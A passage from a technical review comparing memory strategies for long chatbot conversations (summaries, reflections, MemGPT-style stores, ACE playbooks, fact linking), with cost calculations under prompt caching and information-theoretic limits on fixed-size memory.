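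Its store is not a fixed size either, growing from an average of four slots during the first 50 turns to 62 by turns 351 to 400. The context stays bounded because the model reads only two or three slots at a time, and the system rewrites individual entries in the store. The growth seems to have helped little. With a lower threshold, the store averaged barely more than one slot on the second set of questions, and accuracy fell only from 11.6% to 10.4%.

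### When nobody knows the question

MemAgent's results are a poor guide to conversation because it is given the question, q, before it reads the material. A chatbot has to store a peanut allergy mentioned at turn 1 before the user asks about restaurants. *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to this situation, in which MemAgent got a description of the task but received the question only after reading all the material. It scored 0.20 out of 1 on average across nine data sets, and 0.05 on the one made of chat histories. A plain model limited to 32,000 tokens scored 0.46 and 0.29. MEM1 also did badly, with an average of 0.07.

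The best system, Mem-α, scored 0.59 on average and 0.52 on the chat histories. But its memory averaged 129,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 1,000 for MemAgent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of when the model sees the question from the effect of memory size. Mem-α keeps a summary of at most 512 tokens alongside lists of facts and events that can grow. Its training is still relevant to smaller memories because the reward depends on many questions about the same history, and a memory that helps with only one of them scores poorly. Rewarding correct answers wasn't enough by itself. Without an additional reward for well-formed individual entries, the average score on the validation tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.54.

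OnePred, a system by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, derives its training reward from ordinary chat logs. After each turn, the model rewrites a memory of at most 500 tokens using only the old memory and the latest exchange. At the end, it makes three guesses at the user's next message, and other models score the best guess by how well it matches the real one. That score is the reward for every earlier memory update. In conversations of ten turns or more, the model with the trained memory scored 45.4 out of 100, compared with 41.7 for a model they trained to make the same predictions from the full history. The memory model had 200 extra training steps, which may account for part of the difference.

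They also separated the effect of learning to predict from that of learning to remember, which the MEM1 experiments did not. On one data set, the untrained model scored 39.6 with this kind of memory. Training it to predict from full histories raised the score to 43.8, and further training with the memory raised it to 46.0. About a third of the gain therefore came from getting better at writing the memory, and the rest from getting better at the task.

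Predicting the next message is still a narrow goal. The researchers removed conversations where the next message was a random change of topic or depended on new private information, so the model trained on unusually predictable users. The reward also does little to train the model to remember an allergy that will matter fifty turns later. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the memory loses specific numbers, exact wording and minor topics. A broader reward would have to judge whether a whole conversation went well, but Zhou and colleagues note that MEM1's approach depends on tasks with answers that software can check.

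### Memories that people cannot read

MemAgent, MEM1 and OnePred write their memories in ordinary text, so a developer can trace a lost fact through them, as with MIRROR's narrative. A developer can't do this with the memory slots that Jung and colleagues use, because the slots are vectors. Jung and colleagues warn that these vectors can carry outdated or sensitive information into later turns, and that compression is not a way to delete information. A user who asks a chatbot to forget a diagnosis could check whether a text summary still contains it, but couldn't check the vectors in the same way.

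Other researchers store the conversation inside the model itself. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026) writes each turn into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Across five models, this method recalled 63% of the stored turns on average. *Delta N-gram* (2026) tried something similar with a built-in table of short word sequences, but the model answered every question about the stored dialogues with "No information available". The same model scored 57 out of 100 with the dialogue in its context. The table did hold some trace of the conversation, since the model gave correct answers a very slightly higher probability with the right dialogue in memory than with a different one, but the model could not use that trace to answer.

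## Accumulating transcripts, reflections and notes

A system that keeps its old memory contents can wait to select what matters. The price of a flight, for example, stays on record, and the system can search for it if the user asks about Bangkok again. But the record keeps growing, and the relevant part gets harder to find. Four kinds of trace can accumulate in a long conversation, and not all of them lengthen the context.

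| Trace | What a turn adds | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The user's message and the visible reply | The context, until the software trims or compacts it |
| Hidden reasoning | The model's working before it replies | The context, if the service keeps reasoning from earlier turns |
| Reflections | A short note on what to do differently | The context, up to any cap on the number of notes |
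| Entries in an external store | Messages, facts or notes saved outside the context | The store, while the context receives only what the system fetches |

Hsing's comparison labels Reflexion and MemGPT as O(n) and says both accumulate traces "unboundedly", but the original papers describe limits on each. The label fits an ordinary chat transcript better than it fits either system.

### Hidden reasoning from earlier turns

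Hidden reasoning can grow faster than the visible conversation. According to OpenAI, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response. At 5,000 tokens a turn, the reasoning alone would fill a million-token window in 200 turns.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, lists which Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default and which drop it. Opus models keep it from version 4.5, Sonnet models from 4.6 and Haiku models from 5.5. All Fable and Mythos models keep it. Kept reasoning takes up room in the context window, and Anthropic charges for it as input. Developers can override the default to make a model keep or drop its reasoning.

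Developers can make the same choice for OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 on, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, by contrast, keeps earlier reasoning only when it is calling tools, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026).

Anthropic's newest models also tie each block of reasoning to the exact text that came before it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that changing the standing instructions or any earlier message invalidates every reasoning block after the change. The API then either rejects the request or drops those blocks. This makes hidden reasoning hard to combine with a reconstructive memory, because a harness that put a rewritten summary at the start of the context on every turn would invalidate all the reasoning that followed. Switching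 models can also make earlier reasoning unavailable. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Claude Fable 5.1, so it answers without them, although Fable 5.1 can use them again if the conversation returns to it.

Reasoning can also repeat things from the rest of the conversation, so Anthropic tells developers who delete a secret from the history to also delete every block of reasoning after the secret first appeared.

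Models vary widely in how much they gain from their old reasoning. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that took two to eight turns and required calls to software tools. In one condition, the model could see its reasoning from every turn. In the other, the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns but kept the tool calls and their results. A program checked the outcomes, and the researchers ran each condition three times.

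The effect of deleting a model's reasoning ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3. Model size did not explain the difference, since the effect varied by 51.5 points among the three models with 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues recommend testing every new model with and without its reasoning before deciding whether to delete it.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a smaller effect on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark, where keeping the reasoning improved the results of Qwen3 models by about 2 to 5%. One reason is that a model can often redo the reasoning. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when it couldn't see its earlier reasoning, and about 3,600 when it could. Being able to reason at all helped the model more than keeping its earlier reasoning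 did.

Keeping the reasoning may even hurt performance in conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* tested Qwen3.8-Flash in dialogues where the model had a goal. Keeping the reasoning lowered its average results in social role-play, emotional support and persuading people to donate money, but improved them in bargaining. Anthropic states that keeping earlier reasoning doesn't hurt its own models' performance, but gives no figures. The published measurements come from other, mostly small models, so they neither confirm nor contradict this.

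### Reflexion

Reflexion keeps notes about earlier attempts instead of the full reasoning. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, designed it for agents that try the same task repeatedly. Each attempt has four steps:

1. A model called the Actor attempts the task, with any earlier reflections in its context.
2. An Evaluator, which can be a model or a simple rule, judges the result.
3. If the attempt failed, a Self-Reflection model reads the attempt, the judgment and the earlier reflections, and writes a note about what to do differently.
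4. The software adds the note to the memory, resets the task and lets the Actor try again.

One test used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. In a common mistake, the agent acted for many steps as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. The software prompted the agent to write a reflection when it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts with reflections, but stopped improving after six or seven rounds without them.

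Adding a reflection also improved results by 8 percentage points over showing the model its most recent attempt alone, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

However, Shinn and colleagues cap the number of reflections that Reflexion stores, usually at between one and three, so that they fit in the context. The ALFWorld agent received only the last three. With a cap of three, the fourth reflection replaces the first, and the size of the memory is O(1) if each reflection has a limited length.

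Without the cap, the memory would be O(n) in the number of failed attempts, not the number of turns in a conversation. Because of the cap, Reflexion can lose a lesson from the first attempt unless the Self-Reflection model, which receives the reflections still in memory, repeats it in a later note.

### MemGPT

MemGPT keeps everything, but not in the context. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, modelled it on the way an operating system moves data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. The context has three parts:

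- **System instructions**, which explain the memory and the commands for using it.
- **Working context**, a block of fixed size for important facts about the user and the role the chatbot is playing. The model can edit this block, for example to replace a budget of 900 euros with one of 1,100.
- **A message queue**, which holds recent messages. The first item in the queue is a summary of older ones.

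The model has two stores outside its context. Recall storage receives every message automatically. Archival storage holds documents and any notes that the model chooses to save. The model can search both stores and bring the results into its context.

The software limits the context by tracking how full the window is. In the example Packer and colleagues give, it warns the model at 70%, so the model can save important information before any messages leave the queue. At 100%, it removes enough messages to free half the window, and a model writes a new summary from the old summary and those messages. The removed messages stay in recall storage indefinitely.

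Let A_t be the recall store after turn t, x_t the new messages, and C_t the context, with a window of W tokens. Then

A_t = A_(t-1) + x_t

size of C_t ≤ W

The store grows linearly with the conversation, while the context stays within a fixed limit. MemGPT also contains a small reconstructive memory, because each new summary replaces the old one. It rewrites this summary far less often than MIRROR does. GPT-4's window at the time was 8,192 tokens, so half of it holds roughly 80 messages of about 50 tokens each. If the summary contains an error, the model can still look up the original words.

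Packer and colleagues tested whether those originals help. They took five-session conversations, with about a dozen messages per session, and asked about something from an earlier session. The ordinary models received a summary of the past sessions, while MemGPT could search the full messages.

| Correct answers (%) | With a summary | With MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
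| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3 | 93.4 |

This is strong evidence that the summaries had lost details needed to answer the questions. It is weaker evidence for MemGPT's elaborate design, because the comparison doesn't include a model given the whole transcript, even though sixty short messages would have fitted easily into GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token window.

A store also helps only if the model searches it. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory blindness" for cases where an agent has no indication that a fact it needs is in storage. In the holiday conversation, the allergy belongs in MemGPT's working context, which is always part of the model's input.

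Later systems have kept MemGPT's combination of a growing store and a small context. *TraceMem* (Shu, Gao et al., 2026) extracts a user's experiences from dialogue, groups them by topic, and lists the groups on a "memory card" with titles and short summaries. The model reads the card and then fetches the records it needs. This should reduce memory blindness because the card works like a table of contents.

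*CMT-RAG* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores the steps of earlier answers instead. It splits each question into smaller ones and adds a trace for each to a permanent record. Each trace contains the answer, keywords, the source paragraphs and links to any earlier traces it depends on. The model that answers the smaller questions never receives the conversation history. In dialogues of up to 32 turns, it read about 14 paragraphs per turn, and the system gave exactly the right answer 41.7% of the time. The best competing method read 20 paragraphs per turn and scored 38.2%.

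### Agentic Context Engineering

A growing memory can stay in the context if its entries are useful enough to justify the space. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a system that collects advice for an agent in a "playbook", a list of separate entries. Each entry contains a strategy, a fact about the subject or a common mistake. It also has an ID number and two counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful.

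Three roles maintain the playbook, and in the main experiments the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, performed all of them:

1. **The Generator** attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. **The Reflector** examines the attempt and any feedback, such as an error message from a program, and works out what to learn from it. It can revise its conclusions over several rounds.
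3. **The Curator** turns those lessons into a small set of new entries or changes.

Ordinary code then merges the changes into the playbook. It adds new entries at the end, updates the counters of existing ones and leaves everything else alone. To remove duplicates, the code converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combines entries whose lists are too similar. It can do this after every update, or only when the playbook gets too long.

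Of the two rules for memory, ACE mostly follows the accumulation rule. A language model writes each new entry without copying out the old ones, so it can't accidentally shorten or alter them. The software can still correct or delete a bad entry by its number, which is impossible in a memory that only adds text.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks in simulated apps such as email, and on two sets of questions about financial documents. The table gives average scores out of 100. GEPA repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions in response to its mistakes, and Dynamic Cheatsheet is a memory that a model rewrites in full after each task.

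| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| GEPA, trained with correct answers | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE, trained with correct answers | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE, trained without correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, learning during the test without answers | 51.9 | 65.4 |
| ACE, learning during the test without answers | 59.5 | 72.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report an overall advantage over competing methods of 10.6% for agents and 8.6% for finance. The last AppWorld score came after some practice on training tasks, and ACE scored 56.1 without it. ACE also helped newer models, raising GPT-5.1's average on AppWorld's normal tasks from 54.2 to 65.8 when it learned during the test.

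ACE depends on good feedback. An AppWorld agent can see whether its code ran, so it learns almost as well without the correct answers. The financial tasks provide no such signal, and most chatbots don't get one either. On one financial task, labelling terms in company reports, ACE scored 67.3 when it learned during the test without the correct answers, compared with 70.7 for the model with no memory.

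### Context collapse

Zhang and colleagues use the term context collapse for the loss of information that can occur when a model rewrites a large memory in full. In their example, which uses Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, the memory contained 18,282 tokens at step 60 and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no memory.

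The model had discarded more than 99% of the text in one step. To keep it, the model would have had to copy out more than 18,000 tokens. A narrative of a few hundred words, like MIRROR's, needs much less copying, so a sudden loss on this scale is less likely.

A single dramatic case doesn't show how often collapse happens, but a controlled comparison supports the argument against full rewriting. On AppWorld's normal tasks, the average score was 53.3 with no memory, 56.9 when ACE rewrote its playbook in full, and 70.3 when it made small updates. Full rewriting gave about a fifth of the improvement that small updates did. This evidence is about collections of detailed advice, where many entries are useful on their own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need only a short instruction or a single rule.

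They also tested what happens when the playbook receives bad entries. In the task of labelling terms in company reports, they told the Reflector to produce harmful advice at regular intervals.

| How often the advice was harmful | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 78.3 |
| Every tenth step | 77.0 |
| Every fifth step | 76.1 |
| Every step | 66.7 |
| No memory | 70.7 |

Errors accumulated, as Hsing's table predicts for this strategy, but they did limited damage as long as most entries were good. The agent could ignore a bad entry or mark it as harmful. The experiment may overstate how robust ACE is in practice, because bad entries in a real system could contain the same mistake and seem to confirm each other.

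ACE also works with a limit on the playbook's length. When the playbook reaches the limit, the software merges or removes old and less useful entries. On the same financial task, accuracy was 78.6% with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 78.3% with a limit of 100,000. The benefit therefore came from keeping entries separate and intact, rather than from unlimited growth.

### Facts linked to their source turns

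ACE collects general lessons, but a conversation also contains facts that matter only to one user. In *ContextFact*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied how to store these facts. They first gave a model the entire contents of seven existing memory systems, so that a failed search could not cause a wrong answer. On simple questions about LoCoMo, a test set of ten dialogues that average about 600 turns, the model did worse with each of these memories than with the original transcript. So even a memory that keeps adding entries can lose information when it writes them.

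This can happen when an entry leaves out a detail, or when separate entries preserve each statement but lose the connection between them. For example, the entries "The user rejected Bangkok" and "the flight is expensive" could both be true, with no record that the user rejected Bangkok because of the expensive flight.

ContextFact therefore builds each entry around one fact and the context needed to understand it, such as its reasons or outcome, even if the user mentioned the two several turns apart. Before writing the entries, it adds calendar dates to expressions such as "last week". Each entry links to the turns it came from, so ContextFact can return to the original words.

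The system also builds a page of information about each person, object or project that appears in more than one session. A model writes each page from the linked parts of the transcript, and can correct cases where the system confused two people or treated one person as two. Unlike MIRROR, the system reconstructs this information from the original conversation rather than from its own previous summary, so an error in one version doesn't have to pass into the next. But the model writes these pages only after the system has processed all the sessions, so a live chatbot would need to update them as the conversation continued.

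When the user asks a question, the system searches both the facts and the pages, then follows the links between them once to find related entries. With Qwen3.5-27B, it correctly answered 86.5% of the questions in LoCoMo and 91.0% of those in LongMemEval-S, another test of long conversations. It scored about 2 percentage points higher on each test than the strongest competing system and used about a fifth as many tokens of retrieved text.

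Even so, a link to the transcript can recover only what the transcript contains. In the holiday conversation, the model justified Lisbon by its weather in the visible reply, but its case against Bangkok was in the hidden reasoning. ContextFact extracts facts from the dialogue, so it would store the weather as the reason. To recover the real reason, a system would have to keep the hidden reasoning too, or the model would have to state that reason in its reply.

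## What each strategy costs as the conversation grows

A full record makes lost details easier to recover, but on every turn the model must reread whatever part of the record is in its context. Providers charge for this reading by the token, so the bill depends on the length of the context at each turn as well as the amount of new text.

### Tokens read after T turns

Suppose that each exchange adds L tokens and the software sends the whole transcript every time. The model reads about L tokens at turn 1, 2L at turn 2 and T × L at turn T. The total is

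L + 2L + ... + TL = L × T(T + 1)/2

If a conversation is twice as long, the model therefore reads about four times as much input in total. The formula slightly overstates this total because it counts the newest reply as input even though the model is still writing it.

If the software instead keeps one reflection of r tokens per turn, and sends all the reflections with the current exchange, the total is

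r × T(T + 1)/2 + L × T

This also grows with the square of T, but more slowly if the notes are short. This estimate applies only to a system without a cap on the number of reflections, and it excludes the computation needed to write them.

A system that rewrites a summary of S tokens makes at least two calls per turn, one to reply and one to update the summary. If each call reads the summary and the current exchange, the model reads

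2(S + L) × T

tokens in total, and writes another S × T tokens of summaries. Both amounts grow in proportion to T. The table uses exchanges of 500 tokens, reflections of 100 and a summary of 3,000.

| Turns | Transcript: tokens read | Reflections: tokens read | Summary: tokens read | Summary: tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27,500 | 10,500 | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 2,525,000 | 555,000 | 700,000 | 300,000 |
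| 1,000 | 250,250,000 | 50,550,000 | 7,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

### Attention work

The amount of computation can grow even faster than the number of tokens. In attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, a model makes about N²/2 comparisons to read a context of N tokens. At turn t the transcript has t × L tokens. If the model starts from nothing on every turn, the total over T turns is about

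L² × T³/6

Jung and colleagues give this cubic growth as a reason for compressing the history. With the full history, their Llama 2 model took 3.6 seconds when they kept 10 turns, 4.7 seconds with 20 and 7.7 seconds with 30.

A provider can avoid most of this work by storing the results for tokens the model has already read. The model then processes only the new tokens at each turn and compares them with the earlier ones. By the end it has processed each token once, so the total is the same as for reading the final transcript a single time:

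(L × T)²/2

Over 100 turns of 500 tokens, reusing earlier computation reduces the transcript's attention comparisons from 42 billion to 1.25 billion. Rewriting a 3,000-token summary takes about 27 million comparisons per turn, or 2.7 billion in total. With reuse, the transcript needs fewer total comparisons than the summary until about turn 218. These counts cover only attention, and the rest of the model's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens it processes.

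### Why an early change is expensive

The stored results for each token depend on every token before it. If the software changes one word, the results for all the later text are out of date, even where that text is the same as before. This is why prompt caching stops at the first change. *TokenPilot* (2026) gives the resulting cost of the input as a formula, in which α is the price of a cached token relative to an ordinary one:

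cost = α × (tokens found in the cache) + (all other tokens)

Caching lowers the price, and *Silent and Costly* (2026) reports that it can also cut the delay by up to 80%. A growing transcript keeps both benefits.

A rewritten summary usually sits near the start of the context, after the standing instructions and before the recent messages. When it changes, the model has to process the summary and the messages after it again. Moving the summary to the end would let the model reuse its earlier processing of the messages, but it would have to reprocess the whole summary every turn. Trimming also forces the model to reprocess messages. Once MIRROR's transcript passes its limit, Hsing's code keeps the opening and at most the ten latest messages. The set of latest messages changes every turn, so only the processing of the opening can be reused.

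Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, work out when deleting old text is worth the lost cache. Let B be the number of tokens deleted, A the number that come after them, R the number of requests still to come, and c the cached price as a fraction of the ordinary price. Deleting saves money if

R × c × B > (1 − c) × A

The left side is what the deleted text would have cost in later requests, and the right side is the extra cost of reprocessing the text after it. In the paper's example, cached tokens cost a tenth of the ordinary price, and deleting 1,000 tokens with 5,000 after them breaks even after 45 more requests. If cached tokens cost a fortieth of the ordinary price, as they now do for some models, breaking even would take 195 requests.

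They also measured the effect on coding agents in more than 20,000 runs. One common method keeps an agent's ten latest tool outputs and replaces the older ones with a placeholder. For two models, it cut costs by 19% and 25% when cached tokens had no discount, but raised them by 116% and 87% when cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Fetching extra text can be expensive too, because it is billed again on every request until the software removes it. Giving agents a package of relevant code reduced their searches by 18 to 34%, but made their runs cost 33 to 42% more with the same cache discount.

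The cost of reading cached text still adds up in a long context. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that, as the context grew, this rose from 13% to 53% of agents' costs in one set of runs and from 30% to 73% in another.

### A worked example

Costs are in units of the price of one ordinary input token. An output token costs 5 and a cached input token costs 0.1. The comparison assumes that each exchange is 500 tokens long and that the summary always fills its 3,000-token cap. Both systems write the same replies to the user, so those replies don't affect the comparison.

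Each turn, the rewriting system pays

- 2 × (3,000 + 500) = 7,000 to read the summary and the exchange twice
- 5 × 3,000 = 15,000 to write the new summary

for a total of 22,000. Without caching, the transcript costs an average of 500(T + 1)/2 per turn over T turns. The totals are equal when

250(T + 1) = 22,000, so T = 87

With caching, each turn has 500 new tokens at the full price and, on average, 500(T − 1)/2 old ones at a tenth of it. The totals are then equal when

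500 + 25(T − 1) = 22,000, so T = 861

With caching, rewriting therefore takes ten times as many turns to become cheaper. These figures compare total spending since the first turn. For the cost of the next turn alone, a summary becomes cheaper sooner, after turn 44 without caching and turn 431 with it.

### At current list prices

Cached input has become much cheaper than a tenth on some of the newest models. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, a fortieth of the ordinary input price. Putting new text in the cache costs $10 per million. For 100 turns, the transcript costs

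- 50,000 new tokens at $10 per million = $0.50
- 2,475,000 cached tokens at $0.20 per million = $0.50

The rewritten summary costs

- 700,000 input tokens at $8 per million = $5.60
- 300,000 output tokens at $40 per million = $12.00

| Turns | Transcript without caching | Transcript with caching | Summary rewritten every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20.20 | $1.00 | $17.60 |
| 1,000 | $2,002 | $55 | $176 |
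| 2,000 | $8,004 | $210 | $352 |

At these prices, rewriting a summary of this size every turn becomes cheaper than keeping the full transcript only after about 3,420 turns. By then the transcript would contain 1.7 million tokens, but Fable 5.2's window holds 1 million, or 2,000 turns. Rewriting every turn therefore doesn't save money before the window is full.

The result depends heavily on the model. The next table applies the same steps to four models. For all four, putting text in the cache costs 1.25 times the input price, and output costs five times the input price. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from a software directory, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

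| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | Turns until rewriting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | 3,420 (beyond the window) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | 1,710 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | 980 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | 270 |

The last two models cost more to use with long contexts. GPT-6.2 Astra's input price doubles for requests of more than 272,000 tokens, and its output price rises by half. All of Haiku 5.5's prices rise fivefold once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. The table includes these increases and assumes the reply is half of each exchange. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, whose cached input cost a tenth of the ordinary price on OpenAI's September list, the answer is about 650 turns.

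The comparison also assumes that the user replies before the cache expires, which happens after five minutes with Anthropic's cheapest option. On Fable 5.2, rereading a 100,000-token transcript from the cache costs 2 cents, but storing it again after a longer pause costs a dollar. Developers can instead pay twice the ordinary input price to store new text for an hour. A user who replies once a day will miss the cache either way, so the estimate of 87 turns is closer than 3,420.

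A shorter summary or a cheaper model for the rewriting would make rewriting more competitive. The MIRROR narrative that Hsing prints is about 250 tokens long, and at that length rewriting becomes cheaper on Fable 5.2 after about 340 turns. If Haiku 5.5 updated the full 3,000-token summary while Fable 5.2 wrote the replies, rewriting would become cheaper after about 500 turns, though Haiku 5.5 might not keep the right facts.

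The example leaves out standing instructions and hidden reasoning. It also uses only two calls per turn, whereas MIRROR makes three, two of which read the transcript. If its transcript, monologue and narrative were all at their limits, MIRROR would read about 56,000 tokens per turn, compared with 7,000 in the example.

### Compacting occasionally

Rewriting only when the context reaches a threshold can cost less than either extreme. Suppose the software lets the context grow to 100,000 tokens and then replaces it with a 3,000-token summary. At 500 tokens per turn, this happens once every 194 turns. On Fable 5.2, one such cycle costs

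- $1.00 to put the summary and the new exchanges in the cache
- $1.99 to reread them on later turns
- $0.14 to read the full context once more and write the next summary

That is $3.13, or about 1.6 cents per turn. A conversation of 1,000 turns would cost about $16, compared with $55 for the cached transcript and $176 for rewriting every turn. The total grows in proportion to the number of turns because each cycle costs the same.

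This calculation assumes that the conversation takes the same course either way, which may not be true with agents. When Yang and colleagues had a model summarise old context in their coding tests, with cached input at a tenth of the usual price, costs rose by 22% and 28% for two models and fell by 19% for a third. Agents sometimes took more steps after losing information. The equivalent in a chat would be a user having to explain something again.

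### A vendor's estimate

Companies that sell memory systems tend to compare them with a transcript at full price. In *Agentic Context Management*, Dadhich (2026) argues for Synap, a memory service from Maximem, where Dadhich works. Dadhich uses the same formula for a full transcript and compares it with a context held to 4,000 tokens. At 500 tokens per turn, the transcript uses about six times as many tokens over 100 turns and 13 times as many over 200. Dadhich then adds 25% to the cost of the smaller context for compacting it every eight turns and checking the result, and estimates a saving of 80% at 100 turns, 90% at 200 and 96% at 500.

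The arithmetic is correct, but it uses illustrative values rather than measurements of Synap, and it gives every token the same price. Synap's example code also lists newly retrieved memories before the compacted conversation. If the request follows that order, a change in the search results would stop the provider from reusing anything after them. If this happened every turn, while a plain transcript got cached input at a tenth of the price, the smaller context would cost 68% more than the transcript at 100 turns, 9% less at 200 and 61% less at 500. On Fable 5.2, it would still cost more at 500 turns.

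Dadhich does not report speed or tokens used per task. Synap's method for checking a compaction is proprietary, so outsiders can't use the paper to estimate how much time or how many tokens that step would take.

### MIRROR's speed and price

Hsing argues for MIRROR more on speed than on price, since the system does its extra work while the user is reading and typing. In a test with GPT-4o over 400 turns, the median reply took 2.16 seconds, the average was 2.52 seconds, and the slowest took 13.24 seconds. Hsing says the additional calls add about 460 milliseconds and $0.003 to $0.13 per turn, but doesn't break down either figure or report reply times for GPT-4o without MIRROR. Over 100 turns, the extra cost would be between $0.30 and $13.

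In Hsing's simulation, the user typed at around 40 words per minute and read at around 250, both plausible speeds. Typing and reading took up 94.3% of the conversation time and gave the background work an average of about 42 seconds per turn. Someone who skims the replies or answers in a few words would leave less time.

The 400 turns came from 80 conversations of five turns each, which are too short to test how the system scales. At 500 tokens per turn, MIRROR's transcript would reach its 20,000-token limit after 40 turns, and its contexts would keep growing until then.

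| Hsing's claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The median reply takes 2.16 seconds | Measured in five-turn conversations |
| Typing and reading take 94.3% of the time | Measured reply times, simulated users |
| The extra cost is $0.003 to $0.13 per turn | Stated without a breakdown |
| The cost per turn has a fixed maximum | Follows from the limits on each part of the memory |
| Reply times stay constant however long the conversation | Stated, not tested |
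| Traditional systems slow from 5 seconds at turn 10 to 25 at turn 50 | Given as an example, without a test |

The slowdown that Jung and colleagues measured suggests that the last claim is plausible for a model that reprocesses the whole transcript. Prompt caching lets the model skip most of that work, so the delay should grow much more slowly.

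## What a fixed-size memory has to leave out

Capping the size of a summary limits the computation needed for each turn, but it also limits how much the summary can hold. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, analyse this trade-off with rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that relates the size of a stored message to the errors caused by relying on it. Their analysis applies to any memory a system makes from a longer history, whether that memory consists of words, vectors or a model's internal state.

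### A lower limit on error

Let the history H be everything the model has read so far, and let Z be a memory of at most B bits that the system makes from H. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Later a question Q arrives, and the model has to answer it from Z alone.

The first step uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing information can never add to it. The reply depends only on the question and the memory, so it can contain at most B bits of information from the history about the correct answer. The second step uses Fano's inequality, which connects missing information with mistakes. Someone who still lacks many of the bits needed to pick out the right answer must be wrong at least a certain share of the time. Together they give

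error rate ≥ (u − B − 1) / log₂ A

Here u is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who knows the question but has no memory of the conversation, and A is the number of possible answers.

For a random six-digit number, u and log₂ A are both about 20 bits. The limit is above zero only if the memory is smaller than 19 bits, or about two characters of plain text. Any real summary is larger, so the formula sets no limit for a question about one short fact. The formula matters when the answer is long, such as the full wording of a contract. More often, a chatbot's memory must be ready for many possible questions, and that case needs an average over all of them.

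### A hundred facts in 1,000 bits

Suppose a conversation contains n independent facts of b bits each, and the user will later ask about one of them, chosen at random. Because the facts are independent, the information that the memory holds about each one adds up to at most B bits, or B/n per fact on average. Applying Fano's inequality to each fact and averaging the results gives

average error ≥ 1 − (B/n + 1)/b

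If a 1,000-bit memory has to hold 100 facts of 20 bits each, such as six-digit booking numbers, it has 10 bits for each fact. The minimum error rate is then 1 − 11/20, or 45%.

| Facts | Bits available per fact | Minimum error | Error if the memory stores 50 facts exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 10 | 45% | 50% |
| 200 | 5 | 70% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows the simplest strategy, which is to store as many facts as fit and guess the rest. A better encoding could improve on this slightly, but none can go below the minimum, however good the model that writes or reads the memory.

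A memory of 1,000 bits holds about 125 characters of plain text. MIRROR's narrative can be 3,000 tokens long. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 131,000, a token can carry at most 17 bits and the whole narrative at most 51,000, which is in principle enough for 2,550 booking numbers. Ordinary prose uses only a fraction of this capacity because much of it is predictable, but a summary of that length still has ample room to mention a peanut allergy, so if the allergy is missing, the length limit is probably not the reason.

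### Why conversation compresses better than random facts

The facts in a real conversation are rarely independent. The holidaymaker mentions Lisbon in several turns, but a summary needs to record it only once. The model's replies may also contain long explanations that it could write again from its own knowledge, so a summary can leave out, for example, that peanuts are common in Thai cooking.

Users are also more likely to ask about some parts of a conversation than others, so a memory can save space by keeping details such as a budget and dropping pleasantries.

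Colaco and Lahjouji therefore argue that how far the history can be compressed depends on how many bits of it the task needs. The gist of repetitive prose takes few bits and exact retrieval takes many, so the same method can work almost perfectly for summarising a text and fail at finding one detail in it. In the holiday conversation, a short summary could preserve the choice of Lisbon and the reasons for it, but it could not shorten ten booking numbers in the same way.

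### Knowing the question in advance

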